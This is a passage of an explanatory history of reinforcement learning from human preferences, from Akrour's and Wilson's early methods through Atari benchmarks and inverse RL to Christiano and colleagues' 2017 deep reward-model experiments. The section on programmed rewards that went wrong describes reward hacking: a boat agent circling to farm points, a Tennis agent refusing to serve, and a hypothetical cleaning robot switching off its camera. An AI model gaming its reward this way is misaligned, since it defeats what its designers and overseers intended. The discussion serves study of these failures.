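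In both experiments, Akrour and colleagues used a program as the expert to make the results reproducible. For the car, the program chose the run that reached the top soonest or, if none did, the one that came closest. For the patient, it chose the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. Either rule could have served as a programmed reward. The results show that the method needs very little information, but they do not show that a doctor could supply that information or would answer consistently.

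The 2011 experiments used the same kind of judge. In one task, a simulated robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had to cross a maze in which every spot away from the walls looked the same to it. Its policy had 121 weights. It reached the goal after showing the expert an average of 39 runs, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's verdicts alone, without fitting a utility function to them. In this version the expert ranked each run against all the earlier ones, so 39 runs yield up to 741 ordered pairs, though the pairs are far from independent. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the fitted utility cut the number of questions to about a tenth.

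Besides the expert's answers, the method needed many runs that the expert never judged. In the maze, the program tried out 70 policies between one question and the next, or about 2,700 runs over the whole task. Akrour and colleagues designed the method for use without a simulator but tested it in simulation. On real robots, those runs would have taken far longer than the expert's 39 verdicts.

In one variant of the maze experiment, Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to the policy's 121 weights instead of the clustered features. The robot learned very little, and the fitted utility did not reduce the number of questions needed. The usefulness of the verdicts therefore depended heavily on how the robot's behaviour was described.

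### Short snippets and a target policy

Wilson and colleagues thought that whole runs were too much to judge. They showed the expert pairs of short snippets that started from the same state, typically ten time steps long. Their method also does without a utility function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the snippet closer to what that policy would have done:

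P(a preferred to b) = Φ((d(b) − d(a)) / σ).

d(a) measures how far snippet a departs, on average, from what the target policy would produce, and σ sets how often the expert errs. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. With σ at 1, the value used in the paper, the expert prefers the closer of two snippets 84 per cent of the time when their distances differ by one unit. The program uses the expert's answers to infer which policies are plausible targets.

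The learning algorithm can choose its questions in two ways. It can draw two plausible policies and ask about them if they would behave very differently, or it can generate many candidate pairs and ask about the pair for which the answer should change its beliefs most. The second method did slightly better in three of the four tasks but took about ten times as much computation.

The tasks were standard control exercises: swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand (12 policy parameters), balancing a pole on a cart (12), driving a car out of the valley between two hills (16) and keeping a bicycle upright (100). On the car task, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, because many policies drive the car almost identically and random pairs of them often looked the same. On the handstand, though, 25 random questions were enough, and choosing questions carefully hardly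 helped on the bicycle either.

The answers again came from a program. It compared snippets using a good, hand-designed policy and the same formula that the learner assumed, which is about as favourable to the learner as possible. By contrast, when people trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog, their verdict on a step depended on what the dog had done before.

Later work such as *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) paid more attention to human error. The paper modelled the user's limited competence and claimed that a handful of interactions was enough. As Wirth and colleagues describe the model, the judge is always right when two utilities differ by more than some threshold. Below it, the chance of a right answer falls steadily to 50 per cent as the difference shrinks. The program doesn't know the threshold, so it averages over possible values. One test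 was a small grid world that is easy for ordinary RL but hard to learn from comparisons, because some of its states have almost the same true reward. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, applied a method built around a human expert's preferences to a physical robot, the small wheeled e-puck.

### A census of the field

The survey by Wirth and colleagues gives a rough count of this work. Its summary table has fifteen rows of algorithms, one of which is the deep method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The other fourteen cover twenty papers from 2010 to 2016, or about three a year. In six of those fourteen rows, the first author is one of the survey's four authors. The table leaves out some early versions, such as the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues, and methods that use human advice on top of a numeric reward. It therefore undercounts the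 work on human feedback as a whole, but the field it describes is still very small.

Eight of the fourteen earlier methods in the table require either a known model of how the world responds to actions or a simulator that can start from any state. Others search directly for good policy parameters, which according to Wirth and colleagues usually works for fewer than a hundred parameters, so the networks with 121 and 397 weights were large for this approach. Ten of the earlier methods fit a utility function, and only three of those allow anything more flexible than a weighted sum. Only the deep method from 2017 and one that Wirth and colleagues published in 2016 have no special requirements listed in the table.

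Some of the surveyed methods used judgments from real people. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) had a robot arm hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running, and the person rated how comfortable the handover was. Jain and colleagues (2013, 2015) had users re-rank a robot's planned movements in 35 household tasks, such as carrying a glass of water past a laptop. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012, 2015) took preferences from databases of chess games in which expert commentators had marked good moves, blunders and winning positions. Nearly all the remaining methods were tested only on standard toy problems, where a program derived the preferences from a known reward. On these problems, typical methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find the best policy.

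| Work | What it fits | Policy size | Needs known dynamics | Judge | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Weighted sum of under 1,000 clustered features | 121 weights | No | Program | 39 ranked runs (maze) |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Weighted sum of clustered features | 37 and 397 weights | No | Program | About 15 per task |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Probabilities of policies | 12 to 100 parameters | Simulator that can start anywhere | Program | 25 (handstand), 50 (car) |
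| Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012 and 2015 | Weighted sum of 15 designed features | None; picks the best-scoring move | Yes | Chess commentators | 2.12 million |
| Jain and colleagues, 2013 and 2015 | Weighted sum of designed features | None; plans each movement | Yes | People | 20 rounds of feedback |
| Kupcsik and colleagues, 2015 | Flexible curve (Gaussian process) | Few parameters | No | People | Unclear |

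These results are hard to compare, even on nominally the same task. Wirth and colleagues complain that researchers changed the standard problems from paper to paper, adding noise or altering when a run ends. A newcomer could not easily have found out which method was best.

### The price of asking so little

Fifteen yes-or-no answers can lead the program to at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different results. That is very few compared with the number of ways to set 397 weights, so most of what the final policy contains must come from practice the expert never judged and from assumptions. These assumptions are that a weighted sum can express the expert's preferences, that the features capture whatever she cares about, and often that both runs in a comparison start from the same state.

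The assumptions are harmless for a car that two numbers describe completely. They cause difficulties on larger problems, even when nobody has to code the features by hand. Akrour and colleagues named the growth in the number of clusters as the main limitation of their 2011 method. Each record held ten values, eight from the sensors and two from the motors. If all ten varied independently, halving the width of the clusters would multiply their number by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A camera image has thousands of values, so the increase would be far larger. The fractions of time spent in each cluster also leave out the order of events, so they can't distinguish a robot that fetches a key and then tries the door from one that tries the door first and then fetches the key.

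Akrour and colleagues gave the reason for this design in 2011. A person has the patience for only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings, so the description of behaviour has to be chosen with great care. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues concluded much the same about the whole field, whose methods needed "a high amount of preferences or well defined feature spaces". Small tasks were the ones where good features were available.

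The chess work suggests that the cost of labels and the weakness of the models were separate problems, although this account, like that of Tesauro's backgammon networks, makes them look like one. Wirth and Fürnkranz had 2.12 million preferences from human experts at no extra cost, tens of thousands of times what the toy problems needed. Their model was a weighted sum of 15 designed features, and even with that much data it came close to a good hand-written evaluation function but did not overtake it. This evidence is limited because the preferences were noisy and many came from the same games. More flexible models existed, but those built on similarity between examples needed much more computation as problems grew.

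Labels may also have been less scarce than these researchers assumed. At five seconds per answer, a person would take 42 minutes to answer the 500 random questions about the car and about four minutes to answer the 50 selected ones. Saving 38 minutes matters little if somebody is willing to pay for an hour of work. In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that could have answered a million questions overnight. Akrour, Wilson and their colleagues used these programs to show how few answers their methods needed. They did not test how hard a task the methods could master with unlimited answers, so their experiments do not show whether label cost or the model was the tighter limit.

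Using few preference queries made more sense for the robots that Akrour and colleagues wanted to train. Each query requires a physical run, which drains the batteries and wears the parts, and the expert has to watch it. A method that worked only with thousands of comparisons would have been useless to them, however well it performed in a simulator.

By 2012, published methods already showed people behaviour, asked for a comparison, fitted a utility and improved the policy against it. They also included ways to choose informative questions, and Wilson and colleagues had shown that short snippets could replace whole runs. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour and colleagues. A December 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues places the old and new methods in the same part of its table, since both learn a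 utility from compared trajectories and interleave queries with training. The main differences it lists are that the new method represents the utility with a deep network and trains the policy with deep RL algorithms. The basic method had therefore been in print for five years, so a lack of ideas can't explain the delay. The survey still listed policies that act directly on sensor data as something for the field to adopt from deep RL.

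## Atari games and the preference for programmed rewards

While researchers in preference-based RL were fitting policies with a few hundred weights, a team at DeepMind trained much larger networks to play Atari games directly from the screen. The reward was the game's score, and no person judged how the agent played. Much of the field took up the same games. Researchers had good reasons for using scores, but they also kept using programmed rewards where these worked badly, so it is hard to tell whether they did so by deliberate choice or out of habit.

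### The reward hypothesis

In RL, the reward hypothesis is the idea that any goal can be expressed as a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues quote Sutton's 2004 proposal that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received ...". A scalar is a single number, like the reward that the robot on the grid receives at each step.

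The hypothesis doesn't specify the source of the numerical reward. It can come from a game score or from a person pressing a button, so an agent that maximises the rewards given by Cobot's users fits the hypothesis as well as TD-Gammon does. Sutton accepts this. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) discusses the related hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and allows that the reward may come from human feedback.

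Other researchers doubt that a single number can express every goal. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, without accepting or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions that the field should relax. The simulated cancer patient illustrates the problem, since no finite penalty for death is large enough. But doubts about whether one number can express a goal are no reason to prefer a number from a program over a number from a person.

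### The Arcade Learning Environment

Convenience explains the preference better. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented free software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into RL problems. The agent receives the screen, an image of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the score since the last frame. For each game, a programmer writes code once to read the score and detect when the game ends. After that, the reward requires no human work, and every laboratory that downloads the software gets the same one.

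The software can run a game at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. Bellemare and colleagues used this speed to test each learning method 30 times on every game. Each test allowed 5,000 training episodes of up to five minutes. At normal speed, a person could need 12,500 hours, or almost a year and a half without a break, to watch all of one method's training on one game. The software can produce the same frames in about five days.

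Bellemare and colleagues also wanted games made by an independent party, so that researchers could not design a test to suit their own algorithm. Human trainers would have brought this problem back. The people who trained COACH and Deep COACH, for example, had helped to design them.

However, nobody checked whether the scores measured good play. Bellemare and colleagues drew 50 test games at random from 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, offered a single-player mode, ran in the emulator and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. In a few games, including Tennis, the best-scoring of all their agents did not play. An agent that never serves can't lose a point, and without a time limit it could put off serving forever.

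Learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of the 55 games. The agents used weighted sums of hand-designed features. One feature set recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each of 224 screen tiles, giving 28,672 features.

### The deep Q-network

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) replaced the designed features with a deep network, the deep Q-network (DQN). Its input is the last four screens, converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. Two layers of small filters pick out visual patterns, a layer of 256 units combines them, and the output gives one value for each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except when it acts at random to explore. All its actions are random at first, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

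The learning rule is the same one Sophie's agent used, but a network replaces the table. Suppose the agent hits a brick in Breakout and earns 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the highest value the network predicts for the next situation is 4. The target for the network's estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. If the network predicted 4.5, the error is 0.46, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of this error.

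Consecutive screens look almost the same, and the agent's current behavior determines which screens it sees. An agent that keeps moving left would train almost entirely on screens from the left side of the game. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the latest million experiences and trained on random batches of 32. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without this memory.

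They trained on 10 million frames per game, at least 46 hours of play at normal speed, and used the same network and learning algorithm for all seven games. The results, as average scores, were:

| Game | Random play | Best linear learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
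| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the linear learners in all seven games and the human expert in three. Mnih and colleagues claimed the best result in only six games because an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector had scored higher at Space Invaders. DQN fell far behind the expert in games that require long-range planning.

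In 2015, the DeepMind team published results for 49 games in *Nature*, with about 38 days of play on each. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0 and a professional games tester's score was 100. With the 2013 expert's score as 100 instead, DQN's earlier scores are 560 for Breakout and 6 for Seaquest.

Even these programmed rewards needed some adjustment. Scores differ greatly in size between games, so Mnih and colleagues counted every gain during training as 1 and every loss as −1. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell a large gain from a small one, but they did not have to redesign the reward for each game.

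DQN's success also shows how much weak models had held back learning from programmed rewards. Mnih and colleagues recall that attempts to apply TD-Gammon's method to chess, Go and checkers had been less successful, and that many researchers came to see backgammon as a special case. Other work had shown that Q-learning with nonlinear networks could diverge, meaning that its estimates never stabilize, so most researchers kept using weighted sums. After 2013, deep networks became common in score-based RL, while human feedback stayed rare.

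### What a human judge could have added

A human judge had little to offer on most Atari games. DQN made at least 2.5 million decisions while learning each game, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need almost 3,500 hours to rate them all. Rating a small sample and fitting a reward model to it would take less time, but researchers would still rank the resulting agent by its score. The person's labels would therefore either duplicate the score that a program already supplied or, if the agent followed labels that disagreed with it, make the published result worse.

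The benchmark also became hard to avoid. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most RL publications since the Arcade Learning Environment appeared had used it for their evidence, and uses it for that reason, so that new results can be compared with old ones. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits the benchmark with encouraging researchers to build more generally competent agents.

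Human feedback was more useful in games where the score arrives late or rarely. In Bowling, people using Deep TAMER trained an agent in 15 minutes to play better than leading score-trained agents had after days of training. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that an agent acting at random hardly ever scores. A person could have rewarded steps in the right direction, but in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) instead recorded human play and started the agent's training games from moments in those recordings, so that it sometimes began close to a reward. The agent still learned from the score, and it did substantially better than earlier ones.

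Researchers who kept to programmed rewards were eventually right on the Atari benchmark, where the game score turned out to be enough. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a program from 2020 that succeeded on 57 games, using a controller to manage its learning in each. The hard games had taken researchers seven years from the first DQN paper.

### Demonstrations where nobody could write a reward

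Researchers who had no usable reward usually turned to demonstrations before ratings or comparisons. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the approach in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary RL looks for the best behaviour under a given reward, while inverse RL assumes that the behaviour it is given is the best and looks for a reward that would explain it.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Even a useless reward that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore first described the set of all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal, and then gave three algorithms for choosing among them.

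Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an expert without identifying her true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a driver spends 80 per cent of her time in the right-hand lane and 5 per cent too close to the car in front. If the weights on these features are 2 and −3, her average reward is 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.45. If they are 1 and −10, it is 0.3. A program whose driving has the same two averages gets the same reward as the driver under either pair of weights, so it can match her without being given the weights. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance, measured by her unknown reward, within a small number of rounds.

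The guarantee holds only if the features cover everything the driver cares about. If the driver also cares about cyclists and no feature records them, the program can match both averages and still drive dangerously. The designer no longer has to choose the weights but still has to list everything that matters.

The best-known application was a radio-controlled helicopter at Stanford. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used data from a pilot's flights to build a reward function and a model of how the helicopter responds to the controls. An RL algorithm then used both to find a controller. The helicopter performed a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, which no autonomous radio-controlled helicopter had done before.

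Helicopter stunts need a target path as well as a reward. The technology magazine New Atlas reports that Abbeel and Coates first tried to write the paths in code, which worked for beginners' flips and rolls but failed for complex stunts. They then recorded expert pilots flying whole routines, but no two flights were the same and none was perfect. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng) describes an algorithm that works out the pilot's intended path from several flawed flights. In all the tests, the helicopter flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) extended the work to a wide range of stunts.

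Pilots therefore supplied much of what engineers would otherwise have written by hand. According to *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, the pilots' demonstrations determined the target paths and the parameters of the reward. Engineers still had to choose the reward formula that used those parameters.

Demonstrations suited this problem better than judgements would have, because a recorded flight shows where the helicopter should be at every moment, while a comparison of two flights gives at most one bit of information. But demonstrations require a person who can do the task, and nobody can personally demonstrate what one robot in Akrour's swarms should do. Demonstrations also reduced the demand for human feedback, because they covered many of the tasks that experts could perform but had no programmed reward.

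### Programmed rewards that went wrong

A programmed reward can be precise and still encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that they had rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles near the start. If each metre towards the goal earns 1 point, a circle 40 metres across earns 40 points every lap, but an equal penalty for each metre away would reduce that to zero.

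The penalty works because it makes the reward depend only on the change in distance. The general remedy gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except at the start and the end, so the agent can't profit from loops. Extra rewards without this form can change which policy is best (Google DeepMind, 2020). A trainer who praises each step towards the charger but forgets to punish steps away makes the same mistake as the bicycle's programmers, so human feedback isn't the only source of misleading rewards.

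OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives a more famous example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The targets were part of the game's own scoring system, which OpenAI had adopted unchanged, although Google DeepMind presents them as an example of badly chosen extra rewards.

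When agents are ranked by score, this boat ranks above one that finishes the race. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, and that demonstrations or learning from similar games might also help. They had not tested any of these ideas on the boat. They also warned that a reward learned by a neural network might be unnaturally high in situations that match no sensible goal, and that an agent could exploit those too.

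OpenAI refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Amodei, Christiano and four others had published earlier in 2016. The paper describes the problem of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. The paper also describes the problem of scalable oversight. A person may be able to judge well whether a room is clean, but can't inspect everything the robot does. As one approach, the paper proposes showing the agent its true reward in only a small fraction of cases and having it learn to predict the reward in the rest. A reward model likewise learns from human labels on a small fraction of cases and predicts them for the rest.

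These cases made the danger vivid, but they don't show how common it was, because people retell failures that are funny. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a more ordinary problem. Engineers often spend considerable effort adjusting a reward until the best policy under it is the one they intended, which matches Sutton and Barto's account of common practice. A programmed reward therefore requires no human work at each step, but designing it can take a lot of work at the start.

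Theory suggests that writing rewards more carefully will not remove the risk. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if a policy change that raises one can never lower the other. If the rewards rank policies differently and the agent can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, the pair can be unhackable only if one reward is constant. The result is less restrictive when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from. The same limits apply to any substitute for the true goal, including a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

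### The dispute over human judgement

The disagreement continued after human feedback had become standard for language models. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton argue in their 2025 essay that AI has come to rely too heavily on human data. They mainly criticise what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action without waiting to see what it leads to. They argue that this usually limits performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy whose value the expert fails to recognise. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals from the consequences of an action, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for a climate project.

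Backgammon supports the view that human feedback limits how well an agent can play, because TD-Gammon, which learned without such feedback, found a better opening play than the slotting that experts favoured. But the limit depends on how well the trainer can recognise good play, and six of Deep TAMER's nine trainers taught an agent to play better than they did.

Human feedback can also fall on either side of Silver and Sutton's distinction. A person who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good provides a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe in advance does not. Cobot's users gave grounded rewards, since they reacted to what Cobot had just done in their company. The trainer who punishes a checkers move because she foresees trouble is prejudging it.

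They even give human feedback a permanent role. They sketch a system in which a neural network computes the reward from measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the network. A little human data could then guide much independent learning. The system is close to a reward model with richer inputs, and it is meant to catch errors like the boat's before they do damage. They acknowledge that it would not guarantee a perfect match with what people want. The essay reports no experiment showing how much feedback would be enough.

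Silver and Sutton also concede that, before language models, RL had mastered many simulated tasks with clear rewards but had not extended to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They criticize the shift to human-centred methods for discarding much of what RL researchers had learned, but agree that these methods brought a breadth of ability that the earlier work lacked. Their best recent evidence for an alternative to these methods comes from mathematics, where a program can check a proof.

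The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", that general methods using large amounts of computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab. Its goal, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Silver has left DeepMind to start his own company, according to *Learning from Experience* (2026).

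Replies have questioned the emphasis more than the evidence. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that measured results can correct mistaken human assumptions, but objects that an account centred on reward leaves out learning from other people through language, one of the main ways people learn. Scale's *Era of Experience* describes both opportunities and difficulties in the change and calls for new infrastructure to support it. Scale supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

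### How to tell reason from habit

In Breakout, a careful researcher and one acting from habit would both use the score as the reward. They should choose differently only where the score is missing, rarely changes or measures the wrong thing.

The Stanford group was careful. When hand-written flight paths failed, they gave them up and asked people for the kind of data that fitted the problem. OpenAI was less careful with its boat at first, adopting the score without checking it, but later named human feedback as a possible remedy. It is less clear why Hosu and Rebedea kept the score in their work on Montezuma's Revenge. They may have done so out of habit, or because recorded play was an easier way to get past the same obstacle.

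Convention may also explain the preference for programmed rewards. Each researcher had a good reason to use the Arcade Learning Environment because everybody else used it. Such a convention can last even if most researchers would be better off with another, and this one favoured methods that need a score. If this was the main obstacle, researchers should have readily adopted human feedback once a respected benchmark ranked agents by human judgement.

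Records of working time would give more direct evidence. Suppose one group of engineers had logged the hours they spent adjusting a reward, and another had logged the hours they spent labelling to get the same behaviour. If labelling took a tenth of the time and engineers who knew this kept adjusting rewards, habit would be the natural explanation. If adjusting took less time, they were right to continue. Neither the Atari papers nor the encyclopedia entry makes this comparison.

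Before 2017, most researchers also had no good reason to think that human labelling would work with large networks. If they preferred programmed rewards for that reason, their preference should have changed soon after someone showed that labelling worked, preferably on tasks the field already knew. Christiano and colleagues tried to show this by training agents to play Atari games without access to the score.

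## The 2017 experiment: a deep reward model trained on short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train modern deep RL agents affordably on human judgement alone. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch and reward step by step, so the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons per task and Atari agents with 5,500 per game. Most comparisons came from contractors who had not helped design the algorithm.

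### Three processes at once

The system has a policy network, which picks the agent's actions, and a reward model, which takes one moment of play as input and returns a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person for comparison.
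3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers.

The three processes run asynchronously. The agent can train for hours against the current reward model while nobody is labelling, and the model changes whenever new answers arrive. TAMER and COACH, by contrast, could learn only while a trainer watched.

The person sees two clips side by side, each lasting one to two seconds. She can choose either one, call it a tie, or say that she can't tell.

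Christiano and colleagues wanted an RL algorithm that could cope with a changing reward model, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, as COACH does. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. They kept the settings that had worked with programmed rewards, except for one that controls how much the robots explore.

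They also removed other clues about the task. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score. The robot simulator normally ends a run when the robot falls over, which could teach the agent to stay upright without any feedback. They replaced this early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

### From a choice between clips to a reward for each moment

The reward model scores single moments, but people judge whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connect the two by adding up the predicted rewards r over each clip and putting the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula:

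P(clip 1 preferred) = exp Σr₁ / (exp Σr₁ + exp Σr₂).

An Atari clip has 25 time steps. If the model predicts a reward of 0.10 for every step of the first clip and 0.06 for every step of the second, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 73 per cent.

It takes many answers to identify which of the 25 steps made a clip better. Suppose people keep preferring Pong clips in which the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, whatever else happens in them. The model then fits the answers best by giving a high reward to the moments when the ball gets past.

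Training again minimises the −ln P penalty, or cross-entropy loss, here extended to allow for ties. For each comparison it is

−μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred).

The two μ values record the person's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and ½ each for a tie. The loss from a tie is smallest when the model predicts 50 per cent, so training on ties brings the two clips' reward totals closer together. The program discards pairs the person couldn't judge.

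The plain formula assigns almost no probability to mistakes when two clips' total rewards are far apart. If the totals differ by 10, the worse clip has about a 0.005 per cent chance of being chosen, and a person who hits the wrong key adds 10 to the loss. But people sometimes hit the wrong key however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assume that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers pick the worse clip, so its probability never falls below 5 per cent and the loss from one answer never exceeds 3.

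Overfitting was another danger, especially on Atari. The reward model for those games took the last four screens as input, as DQN does, and passed them through four layers of image filters, with about 14,000 weights in total, and then a layer of 64 units. The model learned all its weights from the comparisons, starting from scratch, whereas human feedback in Deep TAMER had adjusted fewer than 2,000 weights.

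Christiano and colleagues took standard precautions. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, then put the models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them. They held back about 37 per cent of the data from each model for testing. If a model did much worse on the held-back answers than on its training data, they increased a penalty on large weights.

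The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and picks those for which the three models' predictions differ most. A pair is worth asking about if the models give the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, but probably not if all three give it 80 per cent. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do in 2012.

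In Atari, the first 500 comparisons use clips of an untrained agent acting at random. The labelling rate then declines, reaching half its initial level after 5 million frames. The early labels train the reward model well enough to give the agent a sensible reward to learn from. Later labels are still needed because the agent, as it improves, reaches situations that the early clips did not show.

### Simulated robots

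The first experiments used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In most of them, a robot such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker or Ant has to move to the right. In others, an arm has to reach for a target or the agent has to balance a pendulum. The simulator has a programmed reward for each task, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. They also ran every task with synthetic feedback to compare people's labels with perfect ones.

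With 700 labels, the agents did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward at every step, though their training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective, depending on the task.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In the conference version, they add that differences in reward scale or in the exploration setting could explain the result.

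On the Ant task, feedback from people clearly worked better than feedback from the program. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The improvement therefore came partly from the researchers' instruction and partly from the contractors who followed it.

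The same is true of the other tasks, because the instructions were detailed. For the Hopper, contractors were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, using its height as the tie-breaker. These instructions describe a reward that a few lines of code could compute. The experiments show that people can pass on a known goal accurately and cheaply, but they are weaker evidence that people can teach a goal nobody knows how to write down.

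### Atari without the score

Christiano and colleagues then trained agents on the same seven Atari games that Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013. Contractors first played each game for five minutes. They then had to choose the clip in which better things happened, ignoring how the agent had got into the situation. Two clips almost never start from the same state, so without this last instruction a contractor might prefer a clip because the agent had more lives left from much earlier play.

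The Atari results were more mixed than those with the robots. In Beam Rider and Pong, agents with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents that learned from the score. In Seaquest and Q*bert, the agents with synthetic labels learned more slowly but eventually did about as well. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up. The Breakout agent reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels, compared with 168 for DQN in 2013.

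In most games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Contractors' mistakes and disagreements may have contributed, as may their uneven working times, which meant that many labels could come from one short stage of training. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, reports that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Q*bert and Breakout.

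In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on the contractors' choices did better than the one trained on the score, and its results were comparable to those of DQN. The player scores by passing other cars, and an agent that explores at random hardly ever passes one, so the RL algorithm learned little from the score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Deep TAMER's trainers had a similar advantage in Bowling.

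Every result with human labels comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for Atari. One author supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. Deep RL results vary from run to run, so a lucky run could account for much of the advantage in Ant or Enduro. The pattern across all fifteen tasks is better supported, and it suggests that a modest amount of extra labelling could make up for errors in people's comparisons. If 5,500 human labels are as useful as 3,300 perfect ones, the other 2,200 take about two and a half hours to collect at four seconds each.

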